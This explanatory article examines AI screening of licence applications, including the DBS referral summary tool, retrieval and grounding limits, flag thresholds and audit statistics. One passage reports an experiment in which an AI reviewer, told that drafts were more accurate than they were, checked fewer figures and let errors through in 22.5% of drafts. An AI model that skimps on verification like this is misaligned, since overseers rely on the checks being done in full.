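# AI screening of licence applications with humans making the final decision

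## How does a regulator review a licence application, and where does AI come in?

A licence is official permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids. This includes planning permission for a house extension, a casino's operating licence, a work visa and the renewal of a nurse's registration. Fitness-to-work decisions, such as whether somebody may work with children, are similar. Regulators decide most of these cases from documents. The applicant sends in forms, drawings, certificates and reports, and an official reads them and grants the licence, refuses it or attaches conditions.

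In AI screening, a software tool analyses the submitted documents before or while the official reads them. It can identify a missing page or a mismatched date of birth, or summarise two hundred pages of evidence. When the tool marks a file or passage as a possible problem, that mark is called a flag. The official still makes the final, legally binding decision. How much this division of labour settles depends on the stage at which the software is used.

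### An application from start to finish

A homeowner in England who wants to build over the garage might apply to the local council for permission. At intake, the owner uploads a form, drawings and a site plan and pays a fee, and the council opens a file. Before anyone considers whether the extension is acceptable, someone does a completeness check, which planners call validation, to make sure that no required document or field is missing.

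Regulators handle incomplete applications differently. The Gambling Commission, which licenses betting and gaming businesses in Great Britain, consulted on wording that lets its staff reject the application, ask for what is missing, or decide on what they have, at some risk to the applicant. For a nuclear reactor, the completeness check is a substantial task. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) carry out an "acceptance review" to check whether an application has enough technical content for them to start work on it.

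The next stage is substantive review, in which an official judges whether the application meets the legal or safety standard. The planning officer looks up the local policies, checks whether the house is in a conservation area, reads the neighbours' letters and perhaps visits the site. Looking up the policies is laborious in itself, because the rules that apply to one house may be in hundreds of pages of documents, as the UK government noted in *AI tool to slash planning decision times*, a press release of June 2026. The NRC's reviews are much broader, covering the life of a nuclear plant from the choice of site to decommissioning, as Lutz and White (2024) explain in a primer on reactor licensing.

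Often the official finds a gap or a contradiction and writes to the applicant for more information. The official continues the review when the applicant replies, and in a complicated case this may happen several times.

To reach a decision in the planning case, the officer writes a report with a recommendation, which a senior colleague or a committee signs off. If the council refuses permission, the homeowner can appeal to the Planning Inspectorate, where an inspector looks at the case afresh. Neighbours have no such right of appeal if the council grants permission. Much of licensing is lopsided in this way, because an applicant will contest a wrongful refusal but has no reason to appeal a wrongful grant. A wrongful grant therefore comes to light only when something later goes wrong, if then.

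### Where the software comes in

Regulators give AI four jobs along this path, and the four leave the official in quite different positions.

At intake, software can check documents as they arrive. Worcestershire County Council uses an AI agent this way for concessionary bus passes, which are an entitlement rather than a licence but involve similar paperwork. *AI helps Worcestershire CC process 2,500 bus pass applications* (Lepone, 2026) reports that the agent flags wrong photographs, wrong dates of birth and unsuitable proofs of address. In its first eight months, it checked almost 2,500 applications and nearly 7,500 documents, and found hundreds of problems that could have caused delays. Staff still oversee each application before the decision, but the files they receive have fewer problems. Mistakes at this stage are unlikely to do serious harm, because a resident whose document is wrongly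 flagged can upload another, and an official can still see any unsuitable photograph the agent misses. The council's count covers only the problems the agent caught, so it can't be used to tell how many were missed.

The completeness check is an obvious place for the same kind of help. The NRC planned to expand its use of AI in acceptance reviews, among other tasks, in 2026. In England, Google DeepMind is building a planning tool with the government that is meant to highlight data gaps, among other things (Google DeepMind, 2026). The official gets the file with a list of what seems to be missing, and decides whether to accept the application, reject it or write to the applicant. Anyone can check whether a drawing is in the file, but a reactor application may include a safety analysis that is too thin to review, and it takes an engineer to see that.

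Summarising the file comes at the start of substantive review, or just before it. The Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) keeps the lists of people who may not work with children or vulnerable adults in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, and many of its cases begin with a referral from an employer. In October 2026 it published a record of a tool that reads the evidence in these referrals. *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) examines that record. The tool extracts the key information into a PDF, with a citation from each point to its source document. The PDF appears on the case when a caseworker first opens it. A team of about 16 handles some 1,200 cases a month, or three or four per person per working day. The caseworkers still have every document, and the DBS states that they review the evidence and make all the decisions as before,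 but they now read the summary first. The DBS describes its decisions as often "finely balanced", and in such cases a page missing from the summary may be decisive.

The English planning tool, a prototype that planners in Barnet, Camden and Dorset began testing in May 2026, goes further. According to Google DeepMind, it summarises the consultation letters, makes an initial assessment of whether the proposal complies with policy, gives citations for the officer to verify, and drafts the final report. The government has committed to having a qualified officer review and approve every assessment. The housing ministry's *Using AI to support planning decisions* (MHCLG, 2026) adds that officers will still weigh competing considerations and apply their knowledge of local context. Even if so, an officer using the tool starts from a provisional answer rather than a pile of documents and a blank report.

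Autonomy Global's *When the AI on Your Drone Waiver Application Meets the AI* discusses a US Federal Aviation Administration notice that requires a person to review all generative AI output for validity, accuracy and completeness. Completeness is the hardest of these to check because a reviewer can check a summary's accuracy by following its citations, but must read everything it summarises to confirm that it is complete, so the summary saves no reading.

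The remaining job is to rank or flag whole files by risk. This happens between the completeness check and substantive review, and it determines who reads a file, how soon and how closely. Computer Weekly reported that the UK government's register of algorithms includes a "Complexity Application Routing Solution" for visa applications. Other systems score applications by how closely they resemble past cases that turned out badly. A flagged file reaches the official with a warning attached. An unflagged file may go to a junior colleague or get a quick look, and where a regulator examines only a selection of applications, an official may never read it.

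### What "more cases reviewed" means

Regulators want these tools mainly to get through more work. *Preparing for AI*, a white paper for regulators, reports that 71% of survey respondents named efficiency and cost savings as key incentives. But "more cases reviewed" can refer to two different gains.

Suppose a licensing board receives 1,000 renewals a year and has the staff to review 200 of them. It approves the other 800 on the applicant's word. If AI summaries cut the time per file by a third, the same staff can review 300. This raises throughput, the number of cases decided per hour of staff time. If the board instead runs all 1,000 files through a screening tool and has its staff review the ones that look worst, coverage, the share of files that get any check at all, rises from 20% to 100%, although the staff work no faster. Most renewals would still be approved without a person reading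 them. A machine check is presumably better than none, but it would be a mistake to count those files as reviewed in the same sense as the original 200.

The figures that governments publish don't match either gain very well. The UK government hopes to cut the handling of a typical householder application from eight weeks to four. *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (Graham, 2026) reports a claim by Basia Sall, the NRC's chief data officer, that AI is already shortening reviews there. These figures measure how long applicants wait, which can fall because files spend less time in a queue, even if staff spend just as many hours on each one.

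There is even less evidence that AI widens coverage. *Helping regulators use AI with confidence*, from the New Zealand Ministry for Regulation, comes closest, but it only expresses a hope that AI will let agencies work at a scale they could not otherwise reach. In some systems, coverage is already complete. English planning officers already handle every householder application, so each officer can take on more cases only by spending less time on each one.

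Suppose 50 of the board's 1,000 renewals have a real problem, such as a forged certificate, which makes the prevalence 5%. The tool flags 40 of those 50, a detection rate of 80%, and the 10 it doesn't flag are misses. It also flags 95 files that have nothing wrong with them, which are false flags. Staff who open every flagged file will open 135, of which 40 have a problem. The 10 misses are among the 865 unflagged files.

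### Which tasks New Zealand considers suitable

*Responsible AI in Action* (2026), the Ministry for Regulation's guidance for the heads of New Zealand's regulatory bodies, distinguishes regulatory tasks that suit AI from those that do not. The ministry considers AI most appropriate for tasks that require neither a statutory decision nor a judgement about whether a person or firm is suitable. Its examples are sorting applications by risk indicators, checking them for completeness, validating data against known rules or thresholds, and flagging inconsistencies for a person to look at.

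The ministry counts licensing decisions, along with enforcement action and compliance assessments, among the "points of consequence" at which human involvement matters most. One reason is that the software works by recognising statistical patterns in its training data. It can produce an authoritative-looking answer from patterns that do not apply to the case at hand, and an official who does not understand how it works will find this hard to notice. The other reason is that a licensing decision affects somebody's rights. That person may challenge it, and the regulator must then be able to explain it. Under section 23 of New Zealand's Official Information Act 1982, people can ask how an agency reached a decision about them, so the ministry wants agencies to document the part AI played. It also expects officials to be able to defend a decision independently of what the AI suggested.

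In one of the ministry's case studies, AI searches the rules and an adviser still reads the application. Advisers at the Department of Conservation handle requests to carry out activities on public conservation land, which meant searching statutory documents that run to hundreds of pages and often exist only as scans. Since June 2025 they have been able to ask an AI assistant questions in plain language and get answers with citations to the official text. About 30 of a possible 80 to 100 staff use it repeatedly, and so far the only evidence that it saves time is their early feedback.

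Sorting applications by risk fits less comfortably on the ministry's list. The same guidance gives a system that flags high-risk licence applications from past compliance data as its example of predictive AI, and the ministry warns that such systems inherit any unfairness or inconsistency in earlier decisions. There is no formal contradiction, because a risk ranking neither grants nor refuses a licence, but the ranking may determine how closely anyone examines an application before the final decision, and that may leave the official little to weigh. The Ministry for Regulation's *AI in Regulation*, a short companion to the main guidance, warns that decisions can drift toward automation without anyone choosing it. In the main guidance, the ministry asks regulators to review periodically how their staff engage with AI output, which helps with the files that staff open but much less with those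 the system has ranked lowest.

Research funding, though outside licensing, gives an example of where such drift can end. Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) describes a call for cybersecurity research in which AI removed half of the applications before any person had seen them. The DBS and the English housing ministry both rule this out by having a caseworker or planning officer take part in every decision. But a caseworker who reads the summary, opens two of its citations and signs has certainly made a decision, but on much less than the whole file. Lawyers ask whether such a decision counts as a human one, and psychologists study how readily people accept a machine's output, or its failure to flag something, a tendency known as automation bias. Both are asking whether an official who decides after an AI screen is still deciding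 on the whole file.

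## How does a screening tool turn documents into flags and summaries?

Before an official sees a screened file, software turns the scans into text, splits the text into passages, selects some of them and uses those to produce a flag or a summary. Each step uses only the previous step's output, so a page lost early is missing from every later step.

Suppose a taxi driver applies to a council to renew a licence, with a 60-page file that includes the application form, a medical certificate, insurance papers and some letters. The council requires a medical certificate less than a year old and evidence that the driver is fit to drive. Page 41 is a scanned letter from a clinic telling the driver not to drive until the next appointment. A good screening tool should flag that letter for the official.

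### From scans to searchable passages

A computer stores a scanned page as a grid of dots, so the tool needs optical character recognition (OCR) to turn the image into letters and numbers. Modern software has little trouble with clean print, but faint photocopies and handwriting are harder. According to the UK government's *Algorithmic transparency recording standard guidance for public sector bodies*, software that digitises old documents for an archive has no significant effect on the public, but if a department used it on paper application forms, poor performance on some styles of handwriting might affect who succeeds. Photographs may contain no text, so a separate image model has to describe them in words.

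The software then splits the text into passages, often of a few hundred words each, and labels each with its document and page so that it can be cited later. The taxi driver's 60 pages might become 100 passages. A split can separate a statement from its qualification. If a doctor writes in one paragraph that the driver can return to work, and in the next that this does not include driving, a split between the two leaves a passage that reads as if the driver is fit to drive. Developers often let neighbouring passages overlap to prevent this, but that doesn't help when the qualification comes three pages later.

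Retrieval is the search for passages that bear on a particular question, such as whether the driver is medically fit. Many tools do this with an embedding model, which converts each passage into a long list of numbers, called a vector, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The model converts the question too, and the software scores each passage p against the question q, usually by cosine similarity:

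similarity(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

The top line multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and the bottom line removes the effect of their lengths. Real vectors have hundreds of entries or more, but this example uses two. If the question is (3, 4) and a passage is (4, 3), the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96, so the passage is close in meaning to the question, while a passage at (4, −3) scores 0.

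The tool passes on only the passages with the highest scores, say the top five. The clinic's letter never uses the words "medical" or "fit", but it should still score fairly well because the search compares meaning rather than exact words. However, the file also contains the certificate, the health questions on the form and several pages of printed guidance on medical standards, all of which are more similar to the question. If passages from these fill the top five places, the letter is left out. The tool shows no error message, because the search has returned five relevant passages, as designed.

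Some tools could skip this step. HKU SPACE's *Run NVIDIA Nemotron and OpenAI GPT OSS models on Amazon Bedrock*, a technical guide, describes an Nvidia model that can take in a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, far more than 60 pages. A developer could give such a model the whole file. The model would then certainly receive the letter, but might still leave it out of the summary.

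### Comparing the file with the requirements

The tool extracts facts from the passages, such as the date of the certificate and the name of the doctor, and puts them into fields. The US Department of Health and Human Services planned a similar system outside licensing. Its *Triaging Notice of Concern Submissions* describes a system still in development, in which AI would turn written notices of concern into structured fields, check how they had been categorised and recommend which ones staff should review first.

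The tool then compares the fields and passages with the list of requirements and gives each requirement a result, such as "met", "not met" or "unclear". There are three main ways to make the comparison, and they fail differently.

A fixed rule suits the date of the certificate. The software adds twelve months to the date of issue and checks whether the result is still in the future. The same date always gets the same result, and an official can explain a failure to the applicant in one sentence. But the rule depends entirely on the date that the earlier steps supply. If a certificate is dated 03/04/2026, the extraction step must determine whether this means 3 April or 4 March, and the rule will produce a definite result even if that reading is wrong. For a requirement like "fit to drive", a rule works only if someone first reduces the question to a box that a doctor can tick.

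A trained classifier measures how closely a file resembles past files that had problems. Developers collect old files that staff have labelled as problematic or clean, and a training procedure adjusts a set of weights until the classifier's scores fit those labels as well as possible. In one of the simplest kinds, logistic regression, the software adds up the weights that apply to a file to get a total, z, and converts it into a score between 0 and 1:

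score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose every file starts at −4. The classifier adds 2 if the certificate comes from a clinic whose name has appeared on forged certificates, and 1.5 if the driver has renewed late. A driver to whom neither applies scores about 0.02. A driver to whom both apply has a z of −0.5 and scores about 0.38. This second driver may have done nothing wrong. The score reflects what happened with similar files in the past, and nobody has yet examined this certificate. A flag based on the score also doesn't point the official to any particular sentence.

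The training labels can also be wrong. If nobody caught a forged certificate, its file is labelled clean, and the classifier learns to give similar files a low score.

A language model, the technology behind chatbots, can take a requirement in ordinary words and a passage, and generate an answer about whether the passage meets the requirement. It needs no labelled files from the regulator. It is also the only one of these methods likely to interpret the clinic's letter, which contains no expiry date and may not resemble anything in past cases. But its answer can change with the wording of the question, and it sometimes produces a fluent statement that the passage doesn't support, an error known as hallucination. Asking the model for its reasons is of limited help, because it generates those too, and they may not reflect how it arrived at the answer.

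The US Environmental Protection Agency tried this sort of comparison on research documents rather than applications, running nine evaluation prompts over 250 documents. Amazon Web Services, which sells the cloud service involved, reports that the results were 85% accurate when compared with manual ones. If that percentage counts individual answers, about 340 of the 2,250 were wrong. A licensing regulator would also need separate error rates for requirements wrongly marked as met and those wrongly marked as unmet, because these are very different mistakes and a single accuracy figure combines them.

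A tool can combine these methods, for instance by using a language model to find a certificate's expiry date and a rule to check whether it has passed. It helps to show the official which method produced a flag, because an expired certificate takes seconds to check, but a flag for resemblance to past problem files may require reading the whole application.

### Setting the flag threshold

The tool flags a file when the classifier's score passes a threshold, which somebody has to choose. The driver who scored 0.38 would be flagged with a threshold of 0.3 but not with one of 0.5. In the earlier example of 1,000 renewals, the tool flagged 135 files and missed 10 of the 50 with a real problem. A lower threshold might have flagged 300 files and missed only 4, and a higher one might have flagged 50 and missed 25. The best threshold depends on how much harm a miss does and how many files the staff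 have time to open, so choosing it is a policy decision, even if a software developer sets the number.

A language model may have no numerical threshold to set, in which case the threshold is implicit in the wording of its instructions. A model told to flag "any doubt about fitness" will flag more files than one told to flag "clear evidence of unfitness", so editing one line can change how many applicants come under suspicion.

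To write a summary, the language model uses the retrieved passages and instructions about what to cover. It cites the label of the source passage for each statement. The summary draws the official's attention to certain points in a file, much as flags draw it to certain files, so points left out may get less attention.

### The Disclosure and Barring Service's tool

The DBS tool described earlier, the Barring Referral AI Summary Tool, produces a summary of this kind. The government's algorithmic transparency record of October 2026, which Illingworth quotes at length, lists three models, all running on Amazon's Bedrock platform. Amazon's Titan Embedding v2 handles the search, Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter Nemotron nano writes captions for images, and OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B writes the summary.

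GPT OSS, which writes the summary, is a text-to-text model, according to the HKU SPACE guide, so it cannot process photographs. If an employer sends a picture of a bruised arm, the model has only the caption to work from, and if the caption mentions the arm but not the bruise, the summary will omit the injury. According to DBS's guide to referrals, the evidence usually consists of papers such as witness statements, minutes of disciplinary hearings and dismissal letters, but it can include CCTV footage and taped interviews. None of the three models is used for sound or video, so recordings presumably get into the summary only if somebody has already described or transcribed them.

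All three models came pre-trained, and the DBS does not use its data to train them further. The tool therefore avoids the problems of a classifier trained on past barring decisions. But it depends on its instructions to identify which details tend to matter in a borderline case, because it hasn't learned this from those decisions.

Staff use the summary at triage, the first look at a case. Triage seems to match the first of the five stages that the DBS sets out for discretionary cases, those that don't follow automatically from a caution or conviction for a listed offence. At that stage staff ask whether the person may have harmed someone or may pose a risk of harm, and whether the person works, has worked or might work with vulnerable groups. In later stages they establish the facts, assess the risk, invite the person's response and decide whether to bar the person. The DBS closes the case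 at any stage if it doesn't have enough justification to continue.

Some errors in a summary are much easier to correct than others. If the summary makes a teaching assistant look more dangerous than the evidence warrants, staff will return to the evidence later. Before barring the assistant, the DBS must also send them all the information it has relied on and allow eight weeks for a reply. If the summary makes the assistant look safer and the caseworker closes the case, staff don't return to the evidence and the assistant isn't asked to reply. Illingworth considers this the more worrying error, and the way the process works supports that view. The DBS has no investigatory powers of its own. It can require certain organisations to hand over information, but it relies on what others know, and a page that the summary omits may be the only record of an incident.

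The DBS may also consider earlier referrals, since several minor incidents can form a pattern. The record describes a tool that reads the evidence in one referral, so the caseworker probably still has to find such a pattern.

The tool summarises every referral that arrives through the online portal. DBS's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026) reports that just over 83% of referrals arrived this way. A caseworker who handles three or four cases a day and does nothing else has roughly two hours for each. That is perhaps enough time to read 60 pages carefully and reach a decision, but not 300. In its business plan for 2026-27, DBS (2026) says it wants AI to reduce manual effort, improve accuracy and strengthen safeguarding. These aims can conflict, because reading the documents behind the summary takes manual effort.

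#### How the DBS tested it

The DBS tested the tool first on fabricated data, then on 15 redacted training cases of no more than 60 pages each, and then on about 140 real cases. The page limit made the second round easier than some real cases would be, because a longer file has more passages that could fill the limited places in the search results. The real cases may have included longer files, but 140 cases is less than three working days' intake for the triage team.

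A test of 140 cases is too small to rule out a low rate of failure. When testers find no failures in n cases, the highest plausible failure rate is about 3/n (with 95% confidence, and assuming that the cases are typical). So even if all 140 summaries had been free of serious omissions, the true rate could still be about 2%, or some 25 of the 1,200 cases that arrive each month. The DBS has published no accuracy figure, as Illingworth points out, so the tool's actual accuracy is unknown. Early tests may also understate errors, judging by the Home Office's experience with a similar tool for asylum cases, a field close to licensing. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (2026) reports that spot checks of that tool's summaries found higher error rates than the pilot had.

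The DBS publishes a quality rate for closed barring cases, which was 99.94% in 2025-26. This rate is little evidence of how good the summaries are, because most of those cases predate the tool. The DBS also counts a closure as wrong only if it later judges the outcome incorrect, so a case closed by mistake that never comes up again counts as a success.

#### The risks the DBS identified

One of the five risks listed in the transparency record is that caseworkers "may place undue reliance on AI generated summaries". The DBS's response is training, guidance, mandatory review of the source material, management oversight and quality assurance. Illingworth objects that all of these are instructions to the caseworker. That is a little harsh, since quality assurance involves a second person, but none of these measures changes what the caseworker sees first.

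Another entry concerns the summary, which may contain "inaccuracies, omissions or unsupported conclusions". The DBS lists citations, automated grounding and reasoning checks, mandatory human verification and quality assurance of a sample of cases as safeguards. It treats inaccuracies and omissions as one risk with one set of remedies, but the automated checks address only part of that risk.

DBS rated its exposure to new technologies, including AI, as a red risk at both the start and the end of 2025-26, though that rating covers the whole organisation, not just this tool.

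### What citations and grounding checks verify

A grounding check compares the generated text with the retrieved passages to find claims that the passages don't support. It automates the check a caseworker makes by following citations. The DBS also uses Bedrock's automated reasoning checks, which test whether a response follows logically from the available evidence.

Suppose an employer refers a teaching assistant to the DBS and sends 80 pages. On page 12, the head teacher writes that the school found no evidence that the assistant had hit a pupil. On page 63, in a statement taken a month later, a colleague describes seeing the assistant hit the pupil. The search returns page 12 and misses page 63, so the summary states that the school found no evidence of an assault and cites page 12. This is badly misleading because it omits the colleague's account. Checking the citation would not reveal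 the problem, since it opens at the right place, the statement matches the text and the conclusion follows from the passage.

This happens because the checks compare the summary with the retrieved passages, but nothing compares those passages with the whole file. As Illingworth puts it, a summary could miss a page entirely and "stay perfectly faithful to the snippets it was handed". Even if the search had found page 63, the language model might have left it out of the summary. A check for unsupported claims would not have caught the omission, because it examines only the claims the summary makes.

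Errors from the earliest steps can also get past the automated checks. If text recognition drops the word "not" from a witness statement, the summary passes the grounding check because it matches the faulty text. A citation is more useful here, because a caseworker who follows it to the original scan can see the missing word. A citation also helps with the photograph of the bruised arm, but only if the summary mentions the photograph. Otherwise, the caseworker will find it only by going through the documents.

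## How does screening change the number of cases reviewed and problems missed?

A screening tool can process a 60-page file much faster than an official can read it. The number of cases the official can review rises by much less than that suggests, because reading is only part of the job and somebody has to check the tool's output. The number of problems missed depends mostly on which files staff stop reading. The worked examples below illustrate the size of both effects with round numbers, which are not measurements from any regulator.

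### The limit on throughput

Suppose an official spends an hour on each case, half of it reading. A tool that summarises the file cuts the reading from 30 minutes to 6, but the official spends another 6 minutes checking the summary. Each case now takes 42 minutes, so the official can decide about 43% more cases in the same time, even though the reading is five times faster.

In general, if reading takes a share s of case time, the tool speeds it up k times and checking the tool adds v, then:

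throughput multiplier = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k + v)

Here s is 0.5, k is 5 and v is 0.1, so the multiplier is 1/0.7, or about 1.43. Even an instantaneous tool would raise it only to 1.67, because 30 minutes of other work and 6 minutes of checking would remain. If checking took 24 minutes with the original tool, each case would take an hour again, and the office would review no more cases than it did before screening.

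Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on chip design, gives a starker example, in which making a fifth of the work 20 times faster speeds up the whole job by a factor of only 1.235. An official who spends a fifth of each case reading would gain no more than that from the same speed-up, even if checking took no time.

Checking AI output can take a lot of time. OpenAI tested its models on professional tasks in *GDPval* (2025), and its announcement described them as roughly 100 times faster than experts. But *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) points out that having experts review each output limits the speed-up to 3.6 times for GPT-5, a 2025 model. Once the experts also redo the work that fails, the speed-up falls to between 1.12 and 1.39 times. A better model would leave less work to redo, but experts would still need to review each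 output.

An official can also reduce v by checking less. In the hour-long case, skipping the check raises the multiplier from 1.43 to 1.67, and an office that measures only throughput would record this as an improvement. Lijo ran an experiment on this with an AI reviewer that checked the nine figures in each draft against company filings. When Lijo told the reviewer that the drafts had a tenth of their true error rate, it checked seven fewer figures per draft and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of drafts, compared with none when it had the true rate. Officials may behave differently from an AI reviewer.

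Mistakes that a reviewer misses can return as rework, which *Queue & AI* (2026) includes in its model. In licensing, an official who relies on a faulty summary might ask for a document that is already in the file, and the applicant would write back. If one case in ten came back and took another hour, the average in the example would rise from 42 minutes to 48, and the multiplier would fall to 1.25. Wrongful grants seldom come back, so they hardly affect the throughput figures.

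### Boards that audit a sample of renewals

Many professional boards renew licences on the applicant's word and check a few afterwards. For example, under its policy *Continuing Medical Education (CME) Post Renewal Audit* (2004, revised 2018), the Maine Board of Licensure in Medicine accepts without verification doctors' reports of the training they must do to keep their licences. Each month, staff ask for evidence from a random 10% of those who renewed the month before, and refer discrepancies to a committee.

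The share audited varies by regulator. New Hampshire's board for respiratory care practitioners audits 10% of renewals, under the New Hampshire Code of Administrative Rules. The Health and Care Professions Council, a UK regulator, selects 2.5% of registrants for audit each time a profession renews, according to its *CPD audit data*. California's dental board audits about 1% of active licensees a year, according to the California Dental Association's *Navigating dental board C.E. audits and requirements with ease* (2020).

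Suppose a board receives 10,000 renewals, of which 500 are deficient, meaning they have a real problem. In a random 10% audit, staff open 1,000 files, about 50 of which are deficient. The other 450 or so deficient files are among the 9,000 that nobody opens.

If a tool screens all 10,000 files and flags 85% of the deficient ones and 5% of the sound ones, it flags 900 files, 425 correctly and 475 falsely. The 9,100 unflagged files include 75 deficient ones. Staff who open only the flagged files read slightly fewer than they did for the audit and see more than eight times as many deficient ones. A tool doesn't have to be very accurate to beat a random sample. If it flagged only half of the deficient files and 10% of the sound ones, staff would open 1,200 files, of which 250 would be deficient.

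Florida made a similar change without AI. In its *CE Broker Frequently Asked Questions*, the Florida Department of Health announced that from April 2006 it would replace its audits of 2% of health care licensees with an electronic check of all licensees, comparing the training hours in a database with the hours required. A contractor would randomly pick half of those who fell short for a full audit over the next two years, and the other half would get no full audit in that period.

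The Florida Department of Health now runs the check during renewal and asks anyone with an incomplete record to enter the missing hours before continuing. Because licensees can report hours themselves, the check probably works better on people who forgot to record a course than on those who would invent one.

Unlike screening alone, a random audit measures how common a problem is. California's board for therapists and social workers reports in its *Sunset Review 2025* (2025) that 68 of the 143 licensees it had audited since March 2024 failed, or 48%. With a sample of that size, the true rate is probably between 39% and 56%. The board receives about 45,000 licence renewals a year, so if the sample is typical, more than 20,000 would fail. The audits therefore gave the board a reasonable estimate of the failure rate but caught almost none of the failures. The number of files a screening tool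 flags can't provide such an estimate by itself, because it depends partly on the threshold for flagging, and nobody knows what is in the unflagged files unless staff sample those too.

### Reading only the flagged files

Screening looks less attractive to a regulator whose staff already read every file. Suppose they catch 450 of the 500 deficient files, or 90%. If they switch to reading only the 900 flagged files, 425 of those will be deficient. Staff might confirm 95% of these, or about 404, because the flag directs them to the problem. They would open 91% fewer files but miss 96 deficient ones instead of 50.

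This comparison depends on how well people read without help. If officials who read everything caught only 81% of the deficient files, they would find about 404, the same as with screening. Licensing has no comparable study, but researchers who compile systematic reviews do a similar job when they sort through thousands of papers for the relevant ones. *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* cites a randomised trial in which single readers missed 13% of relevant studies. In *Successful incorporation of single reviewer assessments during systematic review screening*, which covered 24 reviews, letting one reader exclude papers lost 8.6% of the eligible ones on average. A catch rate of 90% is therefore a reasonable guess for an average reader, but rates vary widely. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews* reports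 that the median share missed was 5%, with a range from 0 to 58%. A regulator can't tell whether screening would increase the number of missed problems unless it knows how many its own staff miss without it.

Whether the time saved justifies the extra misses depends on how much harm each miss does. Lijo proposes a "break-even defect cost", the time saved divided by the number of extra errors that get through. Here staff avoid reading 9,100 files and miss 46 more deficient ones, so they save about 200 readings per extra miss, or roughly 100 hours of work at half an hour per file. Screening is worthwhile if a wrongly renewed licence does less harm than the regulator could prevent with 100 hours of staff time. That is probably true when the problem is a missing ethics course, but not when it is a surgeon who is no longer fit to operate.

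### Using the tool as a second reader

The regulator could instead have officials keep reading every file and use the tool to catch problems they miss. Officials miss 10% of deficient files and the tool misses 15%. If their errors are independent, both miss 1.5% of deficient files (0.10 × 0.15), so together they find about 493 of the 500. This takes more time than working without the tool, because officials have to look again at about 520 files that they passed and the tool flagged, most of which are sound.

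| Method | Files staff open | Deficient files among them | Deficient files caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 10% audit | 1,000 | 50 | 45 |
| Flagged files only | 900 | 425 | 404 |
| Every file, no tool | 10,000 | 500 | 450 |
| Every file, tool as second reader | 10,000 | 500 | 493 |

The last figure is optimistic, because a faint scan or a skilful forgery is hard for both the official and the tool. If r is the correlation between their misses, the share of deficient files that both miss is:

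0.10 × 0.15 + r × √(0.10 × 0.90 × 0.15 × 0.85)

With r at 0.3, this comes to 4.7%, and the pair finds about 476 files instead of 493. The tool adds 26 files to what the official finds alone, rather than 43.

A value of 0.3 is in line with a study of forged evidence, though not of licensing. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) tested 136 members of the public and four AI models from 2025 on real and AI-generated photographs of the kind people submit in civil disputes. The correlations between the people's errors and the models' ranged from 0.26 to 0.34. People and models also had trouble with different kinds of images. People did worst on receipts and lists, the category closest to licensing paperwork, and wrongly rejected 51% of the real ones, while the best model got 90% of that category right.

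A second AI tool would add much less than a person. Tan and colleagues found correlations of 0.66 to 0.84 between models. If a regulator added a second tool that also missed 15% of deficient files, and the two tools' errors were independent, together they would miss only 11 of the 500 deficient files. With a correlation of 0.75, they would miss 59, compared with 75 for one tool alone.

Adding more models helps little. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. A regulator can't count on better models to solve this either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors, as do models from the same developer.

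Adding tools to reduce false flags may also be easier to justify than adding them to reduce misses. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) compared two detectors of AI-written text and found that their false flags were independent, while their misses had a correlation of about 0.2 to 0.3.

### How prevalence changes the result

The 5% prevalence is only an assumption, and audit results suggest that the real figure varies a great deal. *Renewing Your CPA License?* (Cotton, 2025) reports that 16% of the 774 accountants audited by Arizona's state board between 2019 and 2023 failed to send sufficient evidence of their training at the first attempt. In the first nine months of 2024, 30 out of 116 failed, or 26%. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2017) reported a failure rate of about 25% in the audits that began in 2016. In a later notice, it reported 118 failures in the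 190 audits since March 2024, or 62%. Its earlier count was 68 failures in 143 audits. Failures therefore rose by 50 while audits rose by only 47, so some of the first 143 audits were probably still open at the earlier count.

These failures include people who took a course from the wrong provider or lost a certificate, so they aren't a measure of how many practitioners are unsafe. But they are what a tool that checks training records would have to find. With the same tool and 10,000 renewals, the results would be:

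| Prevalence | Files flagged | Flags that are correct | Deficient files among the unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 580 | 15% | 15 of 9,420 (0.2%) |
| 5% | 900 | 47% | 75 of 9,100 (0.8%) |
| 25% | 2,500 | 85% | 375 of 7,500 (5%) |
| 50% | 4,500 | 94% | 750 of 5,500 (14%) |

The tool detects 85% of deficient files in every row, but the chance that an unflagged file is deficient is very low in the first row and about one in seven in the last. Staff spend most of their time on false flags when problems are rare. If problems are common, nearly every flag is correct, which may make the tool look excellent even though it misses hundreds of deficient files.

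### Wrong grants and wrong refusals

Suppose the board lowers the threshold so that the tool flags 95% of deficient files and 20% of sound ones. At 5% prevalence, it flags 2,375 files and misses 25 deficient ones. Staff open 1,475 more files than before, of which 50 are deficient, so they open about 30 extra files for each additional deficient one.

The four models Tan and colleagues tested were at the strict extreme. They never mistook a real photograph for a fake, but on average they caught only 44% of the fakes. A screening tool with those rates would flag 220 of the 10,000 renewals, all of them fakes, and miss another 280 fakes. Because staff would never see a false flag, they might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the tool was reliable.

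The best threshold also depends on how often officials refuse applicants who should get a licence. Suppose they wrongly refuse 2% of the sound files they open. Reading all 10,000 files then produces 190 wrong refusals, while reading only the flagged ones produces about 10. Compared with full reading, screening leads to 46 more wrong grants and about 180 fewer wrong refusals. Staff time aside, a board should prefer full reading only if it considers a wrong grant at least four times as bad as a wrong refusal.

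That ratio is probably too high, because sound files flagged by screening tend to look suspicious. If officials wrongly refused 10% of those files, there would be about 48 wrong refusals under screening, and the ratio would fall to about three. Appeals also make many wrong refusals temporary. For a licence that protects the public from serious harm, a board could easily consider a wrong grant far more than four times as bad as a wrong refusal.

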